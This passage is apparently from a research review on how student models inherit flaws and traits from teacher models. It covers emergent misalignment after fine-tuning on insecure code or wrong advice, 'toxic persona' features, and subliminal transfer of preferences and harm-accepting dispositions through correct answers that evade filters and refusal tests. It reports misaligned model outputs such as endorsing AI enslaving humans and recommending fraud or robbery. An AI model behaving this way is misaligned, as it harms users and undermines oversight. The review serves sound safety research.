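$c_0$ and $c_1$ are constants, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ describe how quickly finer detail loses importance on the source and target inputs. If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are both 1, the exponent is 2/3, so eight times as many source examples cut the residual method's bound to a quarter. When the two sets of inputs are equally large, no method using the same data can improve on the bound by more than a constant factor. The error from matching never falls below a fixed level, however many examples and whatever penalty the student uses. The theorem shows that such cases exist, but it doesn't show that matching always fails this badly.

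The practical difference was smaller in a test with photographs. Yamamoto and Wainwright used small neural networks as teachers to train students to sort images into ten classes, and then blurred or pixelated the target images. Matching did slightly better on lightly altered images. The residual method overtook it as the alterations grew stronger, and in the blurring test its advantage was much larger with the more biased teacher.

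Applying the method to instruction data would be difficult, mainly because text has no obvious residual, since one can't subtract one paragraph from another as one can with numbers. A developer could compute residuals for the student's next-token probabilities, but each position would need tens of thousands of numbers, and those numbers would depend on the preceding words, which change as the student changes. The developer would also have to retrain the teacher in every round to predict these residuals, which is impossible with a model available only through a paid service. Computing residuals also requires correct answers to compare against, but a request for advice has many good responses, and a difference from one reference response isn't necessarily an error. If a developer already has plenty of correct answers for the prompts that matter, they can simply train the student on them.

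### Calibrating a language-model teacher

*Iterative Calibration and Learning* (Hu, Zhang and Simchi-Levi, 2026) adapts the idea to language models by replacing correct answers with scores. Its method, IterCaL, requires a trusted verifier that can give any answer to a source prompt a reward between 0 and 1, but it uses no rewards on the target prompts. The method keeps the original teacher fixed and adjusts a calibrated copy.

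In each round, the teacher writes an answer to a source prompt, and the algorithm picks a random position in it. The algorithm compares the teacher's token at that position with one that the student proposes, choosing between them at random in proportion to the probabilities that the pretrained model gives them. The pretrained model then finishes the answer, and the verifier scores it. The algorithm keeps the comparison with probability $e^{(r-1)/\lambda}$, where $r$ is the reward and $\lambda$ sets how strongly the method favors staying close to the pretrained model. With $\lambda=0.5$, it keeps every comparison with a reward of 1 but only about 14% of those with a reward of 0. Tokens that lead to good answers are therefore chosen in more of the remaining comparisons, and the calibrated teacher learns from these. The student then writes answers to target prompts and adjusts its probabilities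 toward those of the calibrated teacher.

Hu and colleagues prove that the student approaches the best policy it can represent. Their bound on the remaining gap after $T$ rounds shrinks as $(T+1)^{-1/4}$, so halving the bound takes about 16 times as many rounds. A thousand rounds would use 1,000 rewards but about 1.5 million student answers.

They also construct a small example in which direct matching never reaches the best possible student's accuracy. It has eight yes-or-no prompts in two groups of four, and the student can assign only one probability of "yes" to each group. The teacher behaves ideally on six prompts. On the last prompt in each group, it leans slightly toward "yes", although the right answer is "yes" in one group and "no" in the other. A student that matches this teacher averages its leanings and is right 51.9% of the time, while the best possible student is right 53.1%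 of the time. The gap is small, but neither more training nor a stronger penalty for departing from the pretrained model closes it. Direct matching here trains on the student's own answers, so it isn't quite ordinary SFT.

The guarantee relies on the strong assumption that a single adjustment corrects the teacher on both the source and the target prompts. If the adjustment learned on the source prompts is slightly wrong on the target prompts, the bound grows by $2\lambda H\delta$, where $H$ is the maximum answer length in tokens and $\delta$ is the largest error in any token's log-probability. With $\lambda=0.1$, answers of 1,000 tokens, and an error of only 0.001, this term is 0.2, on a scale where a perfect answer earns a reward of 1. Hu and colleagues leave tests on language models to future work.

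The source prompts must also cover every kind of error the teacher might make. In the Fahrenheit example, a verifier that scored only history questions would never reveal the missing subtraction, and the calibrated teacher would pass the error to the student unchanged.

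## How wrong answers produce broader misbehavior

Some students trained on bad answers to one kind of request start giving malicious answers to quite different kinds, which researchers call emergent misalignment. This is surprising because nobody would expect a student that has copied the Fahrenheit mistake to give worse advice about money, only wrong temperatures. The theory of noisy labels doesn't predict emergent misalignment, because the theory describes only the kinds of prompts in the training data.

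The SFT loss compares the student with the teacher only on prompts in the training data, so the student's behavior on other prompts doesn't affect it. Suppose the data contain only programming requests, all answered with insecure code. A student that writes insecure code but is otherwise harmless has the same loss as one that writes the same code and also recommends fraud to people who are short of money. Fine-tuning could produce either student, depending on how the model's earlier training connected the two behaviors, which the teacher's error rate doesn't measure.

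### Insecure code

*Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) describes and extends an experiment that the same researchers first published in 2025. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered solely with code containing a security flaw. On new programming requests, the model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. The researchers also asked it eight open questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. Another copy of GPT-4o judged about 20% of the answers to be misaligned, compared with none from the original model. In some answers the model said that AI should enslave humans, and in others it praised Nazi ideology. The rate of misaligned answers was about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1 and close to zero for weaker models.

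Training on secure code did not produce broad misbehavior, so learning to answer with code was not the cause. A model trained to comply with harmful requests didn't become broadly misaligned either. In the most informative control, the researchers kept the insecure code but changed the requests so that the user asked for the flaw, for teaching purposes, for example. This model learned to write the same code without the broad misbehavior. Betley and colleagues suggest that the misbehavior depends on the intent a response implies. Adding a flaw that the user didn't request and isn't told about looks like sabotage rather than help.

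The effect also appeared in a base model without alignment training, so it can't simply result from undoing such training. But that model answered everything with code, so the researchers had to embed their questions in a web application, where insecure code and misaligned answers are hard to tell apart.

### How much wrong advice it takes

Errors more ordinary than insecure code can also make a model broadly misaligned. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025), a study from OpenAI, tested wrong answers in eight subjects, including health, law, car maintenance and mathematics. For each subject, GPT-4o wrote 6,000 requests, with a correct, an obviously wrong and a subtly wrong response to each. GPT-4o became broadly misaligned after training on any set of wrong responses, but not after training on any set of correct ones. When asked for quick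 ways to make money, the model trained on bad car-maintenance advice suggested bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

Reinforcement learning had a similar effect. When the researchers rewarded o3-mini, a reasoning model, for inaccurate answers in several domains, it became misaligned in many of them. A reward is a single number, so the misbehavior can't have come only from subtle traces of malice in text written by a model told to be wrong.

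Wang and colleagues kept the dataset at 6,000 examples and varied the share of bad ones to find out how much bad data it takes to produce broad misalignment. Mild misalignment appeared at 25% for subtly wrong health advice and at 75% for insecure code. These experiments tracked broad misalignment, so they don't show how much bad data it takes to produce narrow errors.

*How Much of Your Data Can Suck?* measured both performance in the training domain and moral alignment, again with GPT-4o and 6,000 examples, but its account is inconsistent. The abstract reports that 10–25% incorrect data badly damages performance but not moral alignment. The results section calls the effect of the same share on both insignificant, while the conclusion describes a dramatic loss of both at 10%. In the plots, moral alignment suffers noticeably only above 75% incorrect data in finance, health and law, and not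 at all in coding, so the steep loss of alignment at 10% is doubtful. The abstract and the plots do agree that performance suffers at a lower share of incorrect data than moral alignment does.

Audits of current instruction data find that about 2% to 17% of it is faulty, which is below the 25% at which Wang and colleagues saw broad misalignment. They warn that 25% is not a safe limit, though, because deliberate poisoning can work with far less bad data. A model can also pass ordinary tests and still misbehave on prompts that resemble its bad examples.

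### Features that correspond to characters

Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to see what had changed inside GPT-4o after training on wrong answers. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that breaks a model's internal activity into many features, each active on relatively few texts. The researchers picked 1,000 features that had become more active after the training and tested them by steering, which means adding a feature's direction to the model's activity while it writes. Ten of these features had the strongest effect on misalignment.

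In ordinary text, the most powerful of the ten features is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, and the researchers named it the "toxic persona" feature. Adding it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Its activity separated every misaligned model in the main comparison from every aligned one. Its activity also rose when only 5% of the training answers were bad, although those models still scored 0% on the misalignment test.

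Wang and colleagues attribute this to pretraining, in which the model learned to imitate many kinds of writers. If fine-tuning makes the model more likely to imitate a malicious or mocking writer, the bad answers in the training data become more probable and the loss falls. But such a writer also behaves badly on other subjects, so the model's misbehavior spreads to them.

A calculation with invented numbers shows why this could produce a threshold. Suppose the model attributes its training answers to one of three writers: a reliable one who is wrong 1% of the time, a careless one who is wrong 30% of the time, or a saboteur who is wrong 80% of the time. If a share $f$ of $n$ answers is wrong, the log-odds of a writer with error rate $a$ over one with error rate $b$ change by:

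$$n\left[f\ln\frac{a}{b}+(1-f)\ln\frac{1-a}{1-b}\right]$$

With enough examples, the reliable writer fits the data best if fewer than 9% of the answers are wrong, the careless writer between 9% and 56%, and the saboteur above 56%. As the share of wrong answers rises, the student would therefore become unreliable before it became malicious. The kind of error also matters. If a careless writer would make such errors only 5% of the time, the saboteur already fits best when 36% of the answers are wrong. Fine-tuning doesn't literally infer who wrote the data, so the exact percentages mean little.

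### Mistakes the student would believe

On this account, honest mistakes should do less harm than answers no competent and well-meaning writer would give. The comparison of subtle with obvious errors doesn't test this, because GPT-4o was told to give wrong answers in both cases. Models trained on subtle errors were slightly more misaligned, but models trained on obvious errors gave more absurd answers, which the judge classed as incoherent.

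Flawed mathematics is a better test because a wrong sum harms nobody. In 2025, Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced persona vectors, directions in a model's internal activity that correspond to traits such as evil. They find each vector by comparing the model's activity under prompts that ask for a trait with its activity under prompts that ask for the opposite. *Knowingly Wrong* (Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues, 2026) reports that the 2025 work also found that training on invalid solutions to mathematics problems made models more inclined to evil.

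Villegas-Suarez and colleagues then varied how wrong the answers were. They had a model write wrong solutions to school problems and rewrite each one three times, making it worse each time. Another model rated all the solutions, and the researchers sorted them into five levels. For a problem whose answer is 108, a solution at the mildest level sets up the calculation correctly but ends with 110. One at the worst level contradicts the problem at nearly every step and ends with 240. Qwen3.6-27B gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 4% of the time after training on the mildest level and over 60% of the time after training on the worst. Trivia, cooking and sports showed the same trend.

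The worst solutions also read most like sabotage, so this experiment can't separate the effect of what the student believes from the effect of how the answer looks. A second experiment comes closer by keeping the falsehood the same. For each of 12 real events, the researchers made two datasets that asserted the same false outcome. For the first, they told the model writing the answers to assert the outcome and never admit it was false, and for the second, they described a coherent world in which it was true. They removed these instructions before training. Students trained on either dataset stated the falsehood, but the second dataset caused less misalignment for 11 of the 12 events.

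The researchers also measured how clearly the students' internal activity still distinguished the true outcome from the false one. Among students trained on the first kind of dataset, this measure had a correlation of 0.96 with misalignment. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues conclude that a student becomes misaligned when it learns to state what it still represents as false. However, the datasets' wording differed enough for a simple word-counting classifier to tell them apart, so wording may have contributed. The main tests also used only one training method, which adjusts a small number of added parameters.

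If the result holds more widely, the errors most likely to cause broad misbehavior differ from those most likely to get through a filter. A falsehood that the teacher, judge and student models all treat as true would spread, but only as an ordinary factual error. Errors that the student can identify as wrong would be more likely to cause broad misbehavior, for instance when a weaker model teaches a stronger one. A judge that has accurate information could catch many of these errors, but a filter for harmful content would not. Llama Guard, a safety classifier, flagged at most 2.2% of any false-fact dataset. The wrong solutions that Yu and colleagues successfully used for training were genuine attempts at the problems, which probably makes them less likely to cause broad misbehavior, though those experiments measured only mathematical accuracy.

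### Human documents and synthetic answers

The bad answers in these fine-tuning experiments came from language models. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) asked whether human writing could have the same effect. They first made four open models misaligned with bad medical, legal and security advice and found features that controlled the misalignment, much as in GPT-4o. They then searched a million web documents for those that activated these features most, and many of those were about villains, domination or manipulation.

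For three of the features, they selected 1,000 documents each and had a model write a user request that each document could answer. In one version, GPT-4o-mini cleaned up the document but kept its content and tone. In the other, it used the document only as inspiration for a new request and response. For Gemma 3 27B, trained at the same learning rate each time, the results were:

| Training data | Misaligned answers | Incoherent answers |
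|---|---|---|
| Bad medical, legal or security advice | 25–35% | 4–7% |
| Cleaned-up human documents | 4.6% | 32.1% |
| Synthetic pairs from the same documents | 10.4% | 9.6% |

The cleaned-up documents never produced more than 4.6% misaligned answers in any of the three models tested, and higher rates usually came with many incoherent answers. The synthetic pairs were better at inducing misalignment, even when they came from documents that matched a feature of a different model. The documents' content still mattered, because synthetic pairs based on random documents produced only 4.0% misaligned answers in Gemma 3.

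The contrast between the human documents and the synthetic pairs is less clear than it looks. Incoherent answers can't count as misaligned, so a model that gives many of them gets a lower misalignment score. Among coherent answers, the misalignment rates for Gemma 3 are about 7% for the human documents and 12% for the synthetic pairs. For the smaller Gemma 2 at the same learning rate, they are about 9% and 7%. Each rate is based on a few hundred answers at most. The human documents didn't reliably cause coherent misbehavior in these results, but they may still be able to.

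Putting a request in front of a document is also not enough, since the cleaned-up documents had requests too. The response apparently has to read like something an assistant would write. Vetter and colleagues suggest that synthetic pairs may attach a character learned in pretraining to the assistant's role. A villainous answer to a user's question shows the assistant acting as a villain, whereas a blog post about a villain only describes one. The experiment can't separate this effect from that of model-written phrasing, and GPT-4o-mini may also have made the harmful content more concentrated. Testing bad answers written by people to the same requests would help separate these explanations.

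Other experiments suggest that format matters too. Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on number sequences continued by a model told to be evil, which often chose numbers such as 666 and 911. GPT-4o's answers were most misaligned when the questions were worded like the training prompts. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) reports that rewriting datasets in another format while keeping the content, for example by turning bad medical advice into programming tasks, reduced misalignment by 52.5% on average. Teacher-written instruction data already have the question-and-answer form and a model's phrasing, so their errors are in a format that can produce broader misalignment.

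### Accidental rules

A format can become a cue for a behavior even when the training answers are correct and harmless. *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) traces such cases to how developers assemble training data from separate datasets, or chunks, each meant to teach one thing. If a dataset has a distinctive wording or layout, the model may learn to produce the behavior taught by that dataset whenever it sees that wording or layout.

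Murray and colleagues studied Tülu 3, an open model whose developers published all its training data. About 250 of the examples asked when someone invented a thing they hadn't invented, such as when James Watt invented the airplane, and the responses correctly rejected the premise. The trained model also denied that Benjamin Franklin had invented the lightning rod. To test the cause, the researchers trained models with different numbers of these examples. False denials became rarer when they removed some of the examples or added correctly answered questions about real inventions. The models still rejected more than 90% of the false premises.

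The SFT loss explains much of this broader misbehavior. If every training question of the form "When did X invent Y?" has a false premise, a student model that checks the facts has the same loss as one that always rejects the premise. Adding questions with true premises gives the model that always rejects the premise a higher loss.

Other accidental links affected Tülu 3's accuracy. In one mathematics dataset, 23% of requests used LaTeX, a typesetting notation, and 65% of responses used a Python library for algebra. In the other mathematics data, only 0.07% of requests used LaTeX. Tülu 3 can't run Python, so it sometimes made up the output. When the researchers added LaTeX commands to ordinary problems without changing their meaning, the model used the library 50% more often and got more answers wrong. They also gave 1,500 logic questions the layout of a dataset with one-word answers. Tülu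 3's responses became 70% shorter on average and its accuracy fell by 14%, while Qwen2-7B, which hadn't trained on that data, changed little.

Commercial models from late 2025 showed similar faults. When asked whether 5+8=13, Claude Haiku 4.5 answered that this was incorrect and then gave 13 as the correct answer. The models' training data are secret, so Murray and colleagues could not trace the causes. Although these faults don't involve malice, they resemble emergent misalignment in that the training data don't specify how far a behavior should extend, and the student model extends it further than the developers intended.

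### Rival explanations

Steering is the best evidence that emergent misalignment involves a change of persona, because researchers change a feature directly and observe the result. Vetter and colleagues found that when they added one feature to Gemma 3, up to 62% of its answers were misaligned, a higher rate than any of their fine-tuning had produced. Randomly chosen features had almost no such effect in the three other models they tested. These results show that adding certain features can cause misbehavior, but not that fine-tuning causes it only through such features.

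Li and colleagues object that a general change of persona should affect all prompts alike. In their experiments, a model misbehaved more on prompts that, before fine-tuning, produced internal activity similar to that produced by the training data. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the average rank correlation between distance from the training data and harmfulness was −0.73. On a broader set of prompts, the average correlation was −0.75 for four models fine-tuned on insecure code and −0.08 when the same base models were told to be evil, though the correlations in the second case ranged from −0.66 to +0.69 across models. These results don't rule out a change of persona, because a persona could also be stronger on prompts that resemble the training data.

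Their other result is harder to reconcile with a single evil persona. They extracted a direction associated with misalignment from a model trained on insecure code, then removed it from a second copy of the base model that had been trained on bad medical advice. Misaligned answers rose from 4.5% to 15.3%, whereas removing the medical model's own direction lowered them to 1.3%. Different datasets seem to produce different kinds of misalignment. Wang and colleagues likewise found that no single feature matched the full behavior of any of their models.

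A second explanation, from work by Soligo, Turner and colleagues that Villegas-Suarez and colleagues cite, is that training finds broad misbehavior more easily than narrow misbehavior. To give bad advice only on medical questions, a student has to learn both the behavior and its limits, which it doesn't need if it gives bad advice on everything. The success of reinforcement learning, which provides a single number per answer, fits this idea. So does the finding in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) that narrow fine-tuning shifts internal activity in partly the same directions on training prompts and unrelated ones.

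Pretraining presumably affects which way of fitting the bad answers is easiest. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) tested this on small models, using artificial tasks that each had an aligned and a misaligned variant. When pretraining had included more of the misaligned variant, the effects of narrow training on a hard task spread further to other tasks, even relative to the effect on the hard task itself. This explanation is compatible with a changed persona, since adopting a character learned in pretraining may be the easiest way to fit the bad answers.

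Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, propose as a third explanation that harmful training damages the model's ability to keep characters distinct and consistent. They had four models answer a morality questionnaire as 100 different people, ten times per question. After training on insecure code, GPT-4o chose the lowest or highest rating 73% of the time, compared with 19% before. The models also contradicted themselves more when they answered the same question again in the same role, and their consistency score fell by 75% on average.

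The models fine-tuned on harmful data had no detectable loss on a general knowledge test, so overall damage is an unlikely cause. But training on secure code also lowered the consistency score by 60% and raised GPT-4o's share of extreme ratings to 48%, without making it misaligned. Much of the change therefore comes from fine-tuning on code of any kind. The harmful data added to the change in all four models, but Costa and Vicente didn't test whether restoring consistency would reduce misalignment, so the loss of consistency may be a side effect rather than a cause.

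## Behavior passed on through answers that are correct

Wrong answers can produce emergent misalignment, but a dataset without any can still be unsafe. A student model can pick up its teacher's preferences, and even its tendency to put people at risk, from correct answers on unrelated subjects. Checking the answers one by one can't prevent this, because the problem doesn't lie in any single answer.

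### Preferences carried by number sequences

Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, gave a teacher model a system prompt (an instruction placed ahead of the conversation) telling it to love owls, then had it continue lists of numbers. They discarded every response that wasn't a plain list of numbers and used the rest to fine-tune a student model, a fresh copy of the original without the owl prompt. The student showed a much stronger preference for owls, although its training data never mentioned animals. According to *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026), Nature Asia's press release on the version published in *Nature* that April, students named their teacher's favorite animal or tree over 60% of the time, compared with 12% for students of a teacher without a favorite.

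The effect also appeared in data that, unlike a list of random numbers, had correct answers. In another experiment, the teacher model had become misaligned after training on insecure code. It wrote out its reasoning on mathematics problems, and Cloud and colleagues kept only reasoning that reached the correct answer and showed no sign of misalignment. The student still became misaligned, while students of aligned teachers did not. Neither reading the data nor classifying it with language models reliably revealed the hidden traits. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) reports that animal preferences also passed to students in eight further fine-tuning tasks.

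Transfer in these experiments depended on which models were paired. Number sequences from GPT-4.1 nano changed the preferences of another copy of GPT-4.1 nano, but not those of Qwen2.5. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o did affect each other, probably because OpenAI trained both from the same checkpoint. The Nature version, *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, concludes that the two models must share a base model or have base models with matching behavior for the effect to occur.

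### Why a shared starting point matters

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem about this condition. If the teacher and student start from the same parameters, one sufficiently small step of gradient descent on the teacher's outputs never moves the student away from the teacher, whatever the training inputs are. Let $\Delta_T$ be the change in parameters that turned the starting model into the teacher, and let $\Delta_S$ be the student's first step. The basic inequality is:

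$$\Delta_S\cdot\Delta_T\ge 0$$

For squared error, the reason takes only a few lines. Let the matrix $J$ describe how the model's outputs on the training inputs respond to small changes in its parameters. If the teacher has changed only slightly, its outputs differ from the student's by about $J\Delta_T$. A gradient step with learning rate $\eta$ reduces this difference by changing the student's parameters by $\Delta_S=\eta J^{\mathsf T}J\Delta_T$, so:

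$$\Delta_S\cdot\Delta_T=\eta\,\lVert J\Delta_T\rVert^2\ge 0$$

The parameter change that made the teacher express a fondness for owls also slightly changed the numbers it generates. Training the student to match those numbers produces part of the same change in the student's parameters. If the teacher's change came from one small training step toward some objective, the student's training step either improves the student's performance on that objective or leaves it unchanged.

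As *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) explains, the argument holds only if the two models share a starting point, because that gives them the same $J$. With different starting points, the product of the two changes can have either sign. The theorem also covers only one small step, while real training takes thousands. And it applies to a teacher whose parameters have changed, whereas the owl-loving teacher had only a different prompt.

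*Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (Kitkana and Arora, 2026) tested longer training on a small network with ten outputs for recognizing handwritten digits and three extra outputs with no meaning. The teacher learned to recognize digits. The student started from the same parameters and learned only to match the teacher's three extra outputs on images of random noise, yet it classified 55% of real digits correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. On average, the student's training steps pointed only very slightly toward better digit recognition (cosine similarity 0.0075), but 78% of them pointed that way. When the researchers removed the part of each step that pointed toward better digit recognition, accuracy fell to 10%, while the student still matched the extra outputs equally well.

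The inequality allows the product to be zero, which happens when the teacher's trait does not affect its outputs on the training inputs. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, found cases close to this. They taught networks to recognize both digits and clothing, then trained the teachers to confuse trousers with sandals. Students that matched only the digit outputs inherited essentially none of the confusion in one common type of image network, and about 41% of it in a small, simpler network. A shared starting point therefore makes transfer possible but does not guarantee a noticeable amount.

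### Correct science answers from altered teachers

*Imprinting* (Tang and Yen, 2026) tested ordinary reasoning answers instead of numbers and found hidden transfer between model families. This suggests that transfer does not always require a shared starting point, so a developer cannot rely on avoiding it by using a teacher from another family.

Tang and Yen made two altered copies of Qwen3-32B using 22 scenarios, each ending in a decision. They trained one copy to continue the scenarios by accepting a risk of harm while they pushed its internal activity toward the opposite choice, so that the disposition would persist under such pressure. They trained the other copy to avoid harm while they pushed its activity toward accepting it. They then tested the models on ManagerBench, in which a model managing an operation must choose between its goal and avoiding a stated risk of injury to people.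 The original model avoided harm in 50.6% of scenarios, the harm-accepting copy in 24.9% and the harm-avoiding copy in 56.3%. The copies' scores for knowledge, following instructions and refusing harmful requests didn't change significantly.

The teachers then used step-by-step reasoning to answer questions from a pool of 16,364, mostly on science and mathematics. Tang and Yen checked the final answers against an answer key or, for free-form questions, had a model from a third family compare them with a reference answer. They kept only questions that every version of the teacher had answered correctly at least once, and used one correct response per question from each version. The datasets therefore covered the same questions, and they contained no harmful requests or refusals.

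The students came from other model families or an earlier Qwen generation. They generally improved at science questions they hadn't seen, as intended, but they also moved toward their teacher's disposition:

| Teacher that wrote the correct answers | Harm avoidance, Qwen2.5-7B | Harm avoidance, Granite-4.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Harm-accepting | 31.0% | 28.0% |
| Unaltered | 45.6% | 44.7% |
| Harm-avoiding | 58.7% | 51.5% |

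The gap between students of the two altered teachers was 27.7 points for Qwen2.5-7B and 23.5 for Granite-4.1-8B. Ministral-8B showed a smaller gap in the same direction. In one scenario, a new routing system would halve delivery times but carry a 5% chance of minor injuries to pedestrians. Both Granite students listed much the same benefits and risks, but the student of the harm-accepting teacher chose the faster routes, while the student of the harm-avoiding teacher kept the safe ones. The harm-avoiding teacher's students also gave up their goal more often when only property was at risk, so they had become more cautious in general, not just more protective of people.

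The effect was weaker when Tang and Yen repeated the experiment with altered copies of Mistral-Small-3.2-24B as teachers. Among the students, Ministral-8B kept the full order, but with smaller differences. Qwen2.5-7B still avoided harm more often after learning from the harm-avoiding teacher than from the harm-accepting one, but the unaltered teacher's student didn't consistently fall between the two. Granite-4.1-8B showed little difference. The two Mistral teachers differed by 26.8 points in harm avoidance, compared with 31.4 for the Qwen teachers, so the smaller difference between teachers probably explains little of the weaker effect. Tang and Yen did not identify the cause.

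The choice of teacher had no consistent effect on the students' scores on two tests of whether a model refuses harmful requests. The altered teachers' own scores hadn't changed significantly either, so their students had little to inherit. Refusal tests alone could therefore miss a large change in how a model weighs harm to people.

The behavior passed on even without teacher-written text. In a further experiment, two students wrote their own answers to knowledge questions, and the teacher supplied only the probabilities it would have given to the students' tokens. The students still avoided harm less often when the teacher was the harm-accepting one, by 7.4 points for Qwen2.5-7B and 9.1 points for Granite-4.1-8B.

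### The tokens on which teachers differ

Tang and Yen examined divergence tokens to find out what in the correct answers passed on the disposition. Earlier work by Schrodi and colleagues had linked these tokens to transfer through number sequences. At each position in a response, Tang and Yen gave both altered teachers the same preceding text and recorded each teacher's most likely next token. A token in the response is a divergence token if the teacher that generated the response predicted it and the other teacher predicted a different one.

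Only about 2% of positions held divergence tokens, and most of these were ordinary words. They included "spread", "how" and "rather" in the harm-accepting teacher's responses, and "hold", "outcome" and "held" in the harm-avoiding teacher's. The same word could be a divergence token in one sentence and not in another. "How" was one in 35% of its occurrences in the harm-accepting teacher's responses, but never in the other teacher's. A list of suspicious words would therefore make a poor filter.

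Tang and Yen then trained new students on the same responses but left the divergence tokens out of the loss. As a control, they left out an equal number of other tokens at random:

| Tokens left out of the loss | Gap, Qwen2.5-7B | Gap, Granite-4.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.7 points | 23.5 points |
| Random tokens | 27.1 points | 26.1 points |
| Divergence tokens | 19.6 points | 9.5 points |

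Leaving out the divergence tokens, a small share of the total, removed 29% of the gap for Qwen2.5-7B and 59% for Granite-4.1-8B, without a significant change in science accuracy. But for Qwen2.5-7B, nearly all of the change came from the harm-avoiding teacher's student, whose harm avoidance fell from 58.7% to 51.3%. Harm avoidance in the harm-accepting teacher's student rose only from 31.0% to 31.7%, so the method would hardly have helped a developer who had used that teacher by mistake. The method also requires comparing the teacher with a second version of it, and a developer who doesn't suspect a particular trait wouldn't know which version to use.

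Paraphrasing the answers didn't remove the teachers' influence on the students. Tang and Yen had each of the three untrained student models paraphrase the Qwen teachers' responses, kept only the questions whose rewritten answers were still correct, and trained all three students on each set. In all nine combinations, the student trained on the harm-avoiding teacher's answers still avoided harm significantly more often than the one trained on the harm-accepting teacher's answers. This may be partly because paraphrasing leaves many words in place. After Qwen2.5-7B had rewritten the responses, 63–66% of the words chosen from the original divergence positions were still divergence tokens. Preference fine-tuning after the transfer didn't eliminate the source teacher's effect either.

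### What a right-or-wrong label leaves out

The theory of noisy labelers describes each vote as right or wrong. By that measure, Tang and Yen's datasets were equally good, because every final answer in them had passed the same check. A label model would give both teachers the same accuracy on these items, with no errors that could be correlated, so it could not predict that their students would differ by more than 20 points on another task.

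The SFT loss makes the difference easier to understand. Let $q(y\mid x)$ be the probability that a teacher writes response $y$ to request $x$, and let $C(x)$ be the set of all correct responses. If a filter keeps only correct responses, the student trains on the distribution:

$$\tilde q(y\mid x)=\frac{q(y\mid x)}{\sum_{y'\in C(x)}q(y'\mid x)}\qquad\text{for } y\in C(x)$$

Filtering removes wrong responses but preserves the relative frequencies of the teacher's correct ones. Suppose a question has two correct explanations, and one teacher writes the first 70% of the time while another writes it 30% of the time. Neither makes errors, but the loss trains their students toward different distributions. A better checker can't correct this, since both explanations should pass.

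As with emergent misalignment, the loss doesn't explain why the behavior spreads to other subjects, such as why a preference between two explanations of a physics problem should affect decisions about delivery routes. A theory of inherited behavior therefore has to include the teacher's error rate, its habits in correct responses, and how those habits are connected to other behavior. Developers also need to test the teacher itself for unwanted behavior, because an audit of its answers may find nothing.

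Tang and Yen did not check every step of the reasoning, so some responses may have reached correct answers through flawed steps. Such flaws could account for part of the transfer, although the two teachers had nearly the same accuracy on the knowledge tests.

### Rival accounts of the mechanism

One explanation is that each example carries a tiny trace of the trait and that training adds these traces up. Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, build on the observation that a model's log-probabilities have a fairly simple structure. For a system prompt $s$, a request $p$ and a response $r$:

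$$\log \Pr[r\mid s,p]\approx\langle\psi(p,r),\phi(s)\rangle$$

Here $\phi(s)$ and $\psi(p,r)$ are vectors with roughly 10,000 entries, and the brackets denote their inner product. The account is called log-linearity because the log-probability is linear in each vector. Subtracting $\phi$ without any prompt from $\phi$ with the owl prompt gives an "owl direction". Most examples have a small positive or negative component along this direction, even when they have nothing to do with owls. For responses from an owl-loving teacher, the component is positive on average.

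Such weak signals can become strong over many training examples. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each example pushes the student along the owl direction by 0.01 on average, with a standard deviation of 1. Over $n$ independent examples, the total push averages $0.01n$, while its random variation grows only as $\sqrt n$. The random variation is ten times the signal at 100 examples and equal to it at 10,000. At a million examples, the signal is ten times the random variation. *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (2026) notes that existing demonstrations usually use tens of thousands of examples.

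Liu, Dong and colleagues tested this accumulation in *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026). They scored each number sequence by how much more probable it was under the teacher's special prompt than under neutral ones. A sequence's score correlated weakly with its immediate effect on the student (0.05 to 0.27). But when they grouped sequences by score and trained a student on each group for 200 steps, the correlation between a group's average score and its student's total movement toward the trait was 0.77 to 0.85.

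*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more specific mechanism. Distillation means training a student model to imitate a teacher model's outputs, and a steering vector is a direction added to a model's activations to change its behavior. Blank and colleagues found that a prompt to love cats acts largely like a steering vector, and that the student learns a similar one. When they removed the vector from the prompted teacher while it wrote the numbers, nearly all of the transfer disappeared. When they added the vector to a teacher without the prompt, the student acquired the preference. Undoing the student's own shift along its learned vector removed over half of the preference. Preferences for four animals whose vectors couldn't steer the model, including raccoons and frogs, didn't transfer to students either.

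The two accounts are compatible when the teacher and student share a base model, but they lead to different expectations for other pairs. Aden-Ali and colleagues assume that different models represent examples in similar ways, so a dataset can affect several model families alike. They selected examples with small components along a target direction, such as answering in Spanish, from an ordinary preference dataset that contained no Spanish. Students trained on these examples acquired the target behavior, including students from other families. Blank and colleagues expect little transfer between families, because the effect of a steering vector on meaningless numbers is specific to each model.

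Tang and Yen's results support transfer between model families, but they don't refute the steering-vector account. Blank and colleagues distinguish a vector's effects on meaning, which other models may share, from effects specific to one model. Filtered number sequences preserve only the model-specific effects, whereas several paragraphs of reasoning could preserve both. That would explain why the choice of model family matters so much with numbers and less with prose.

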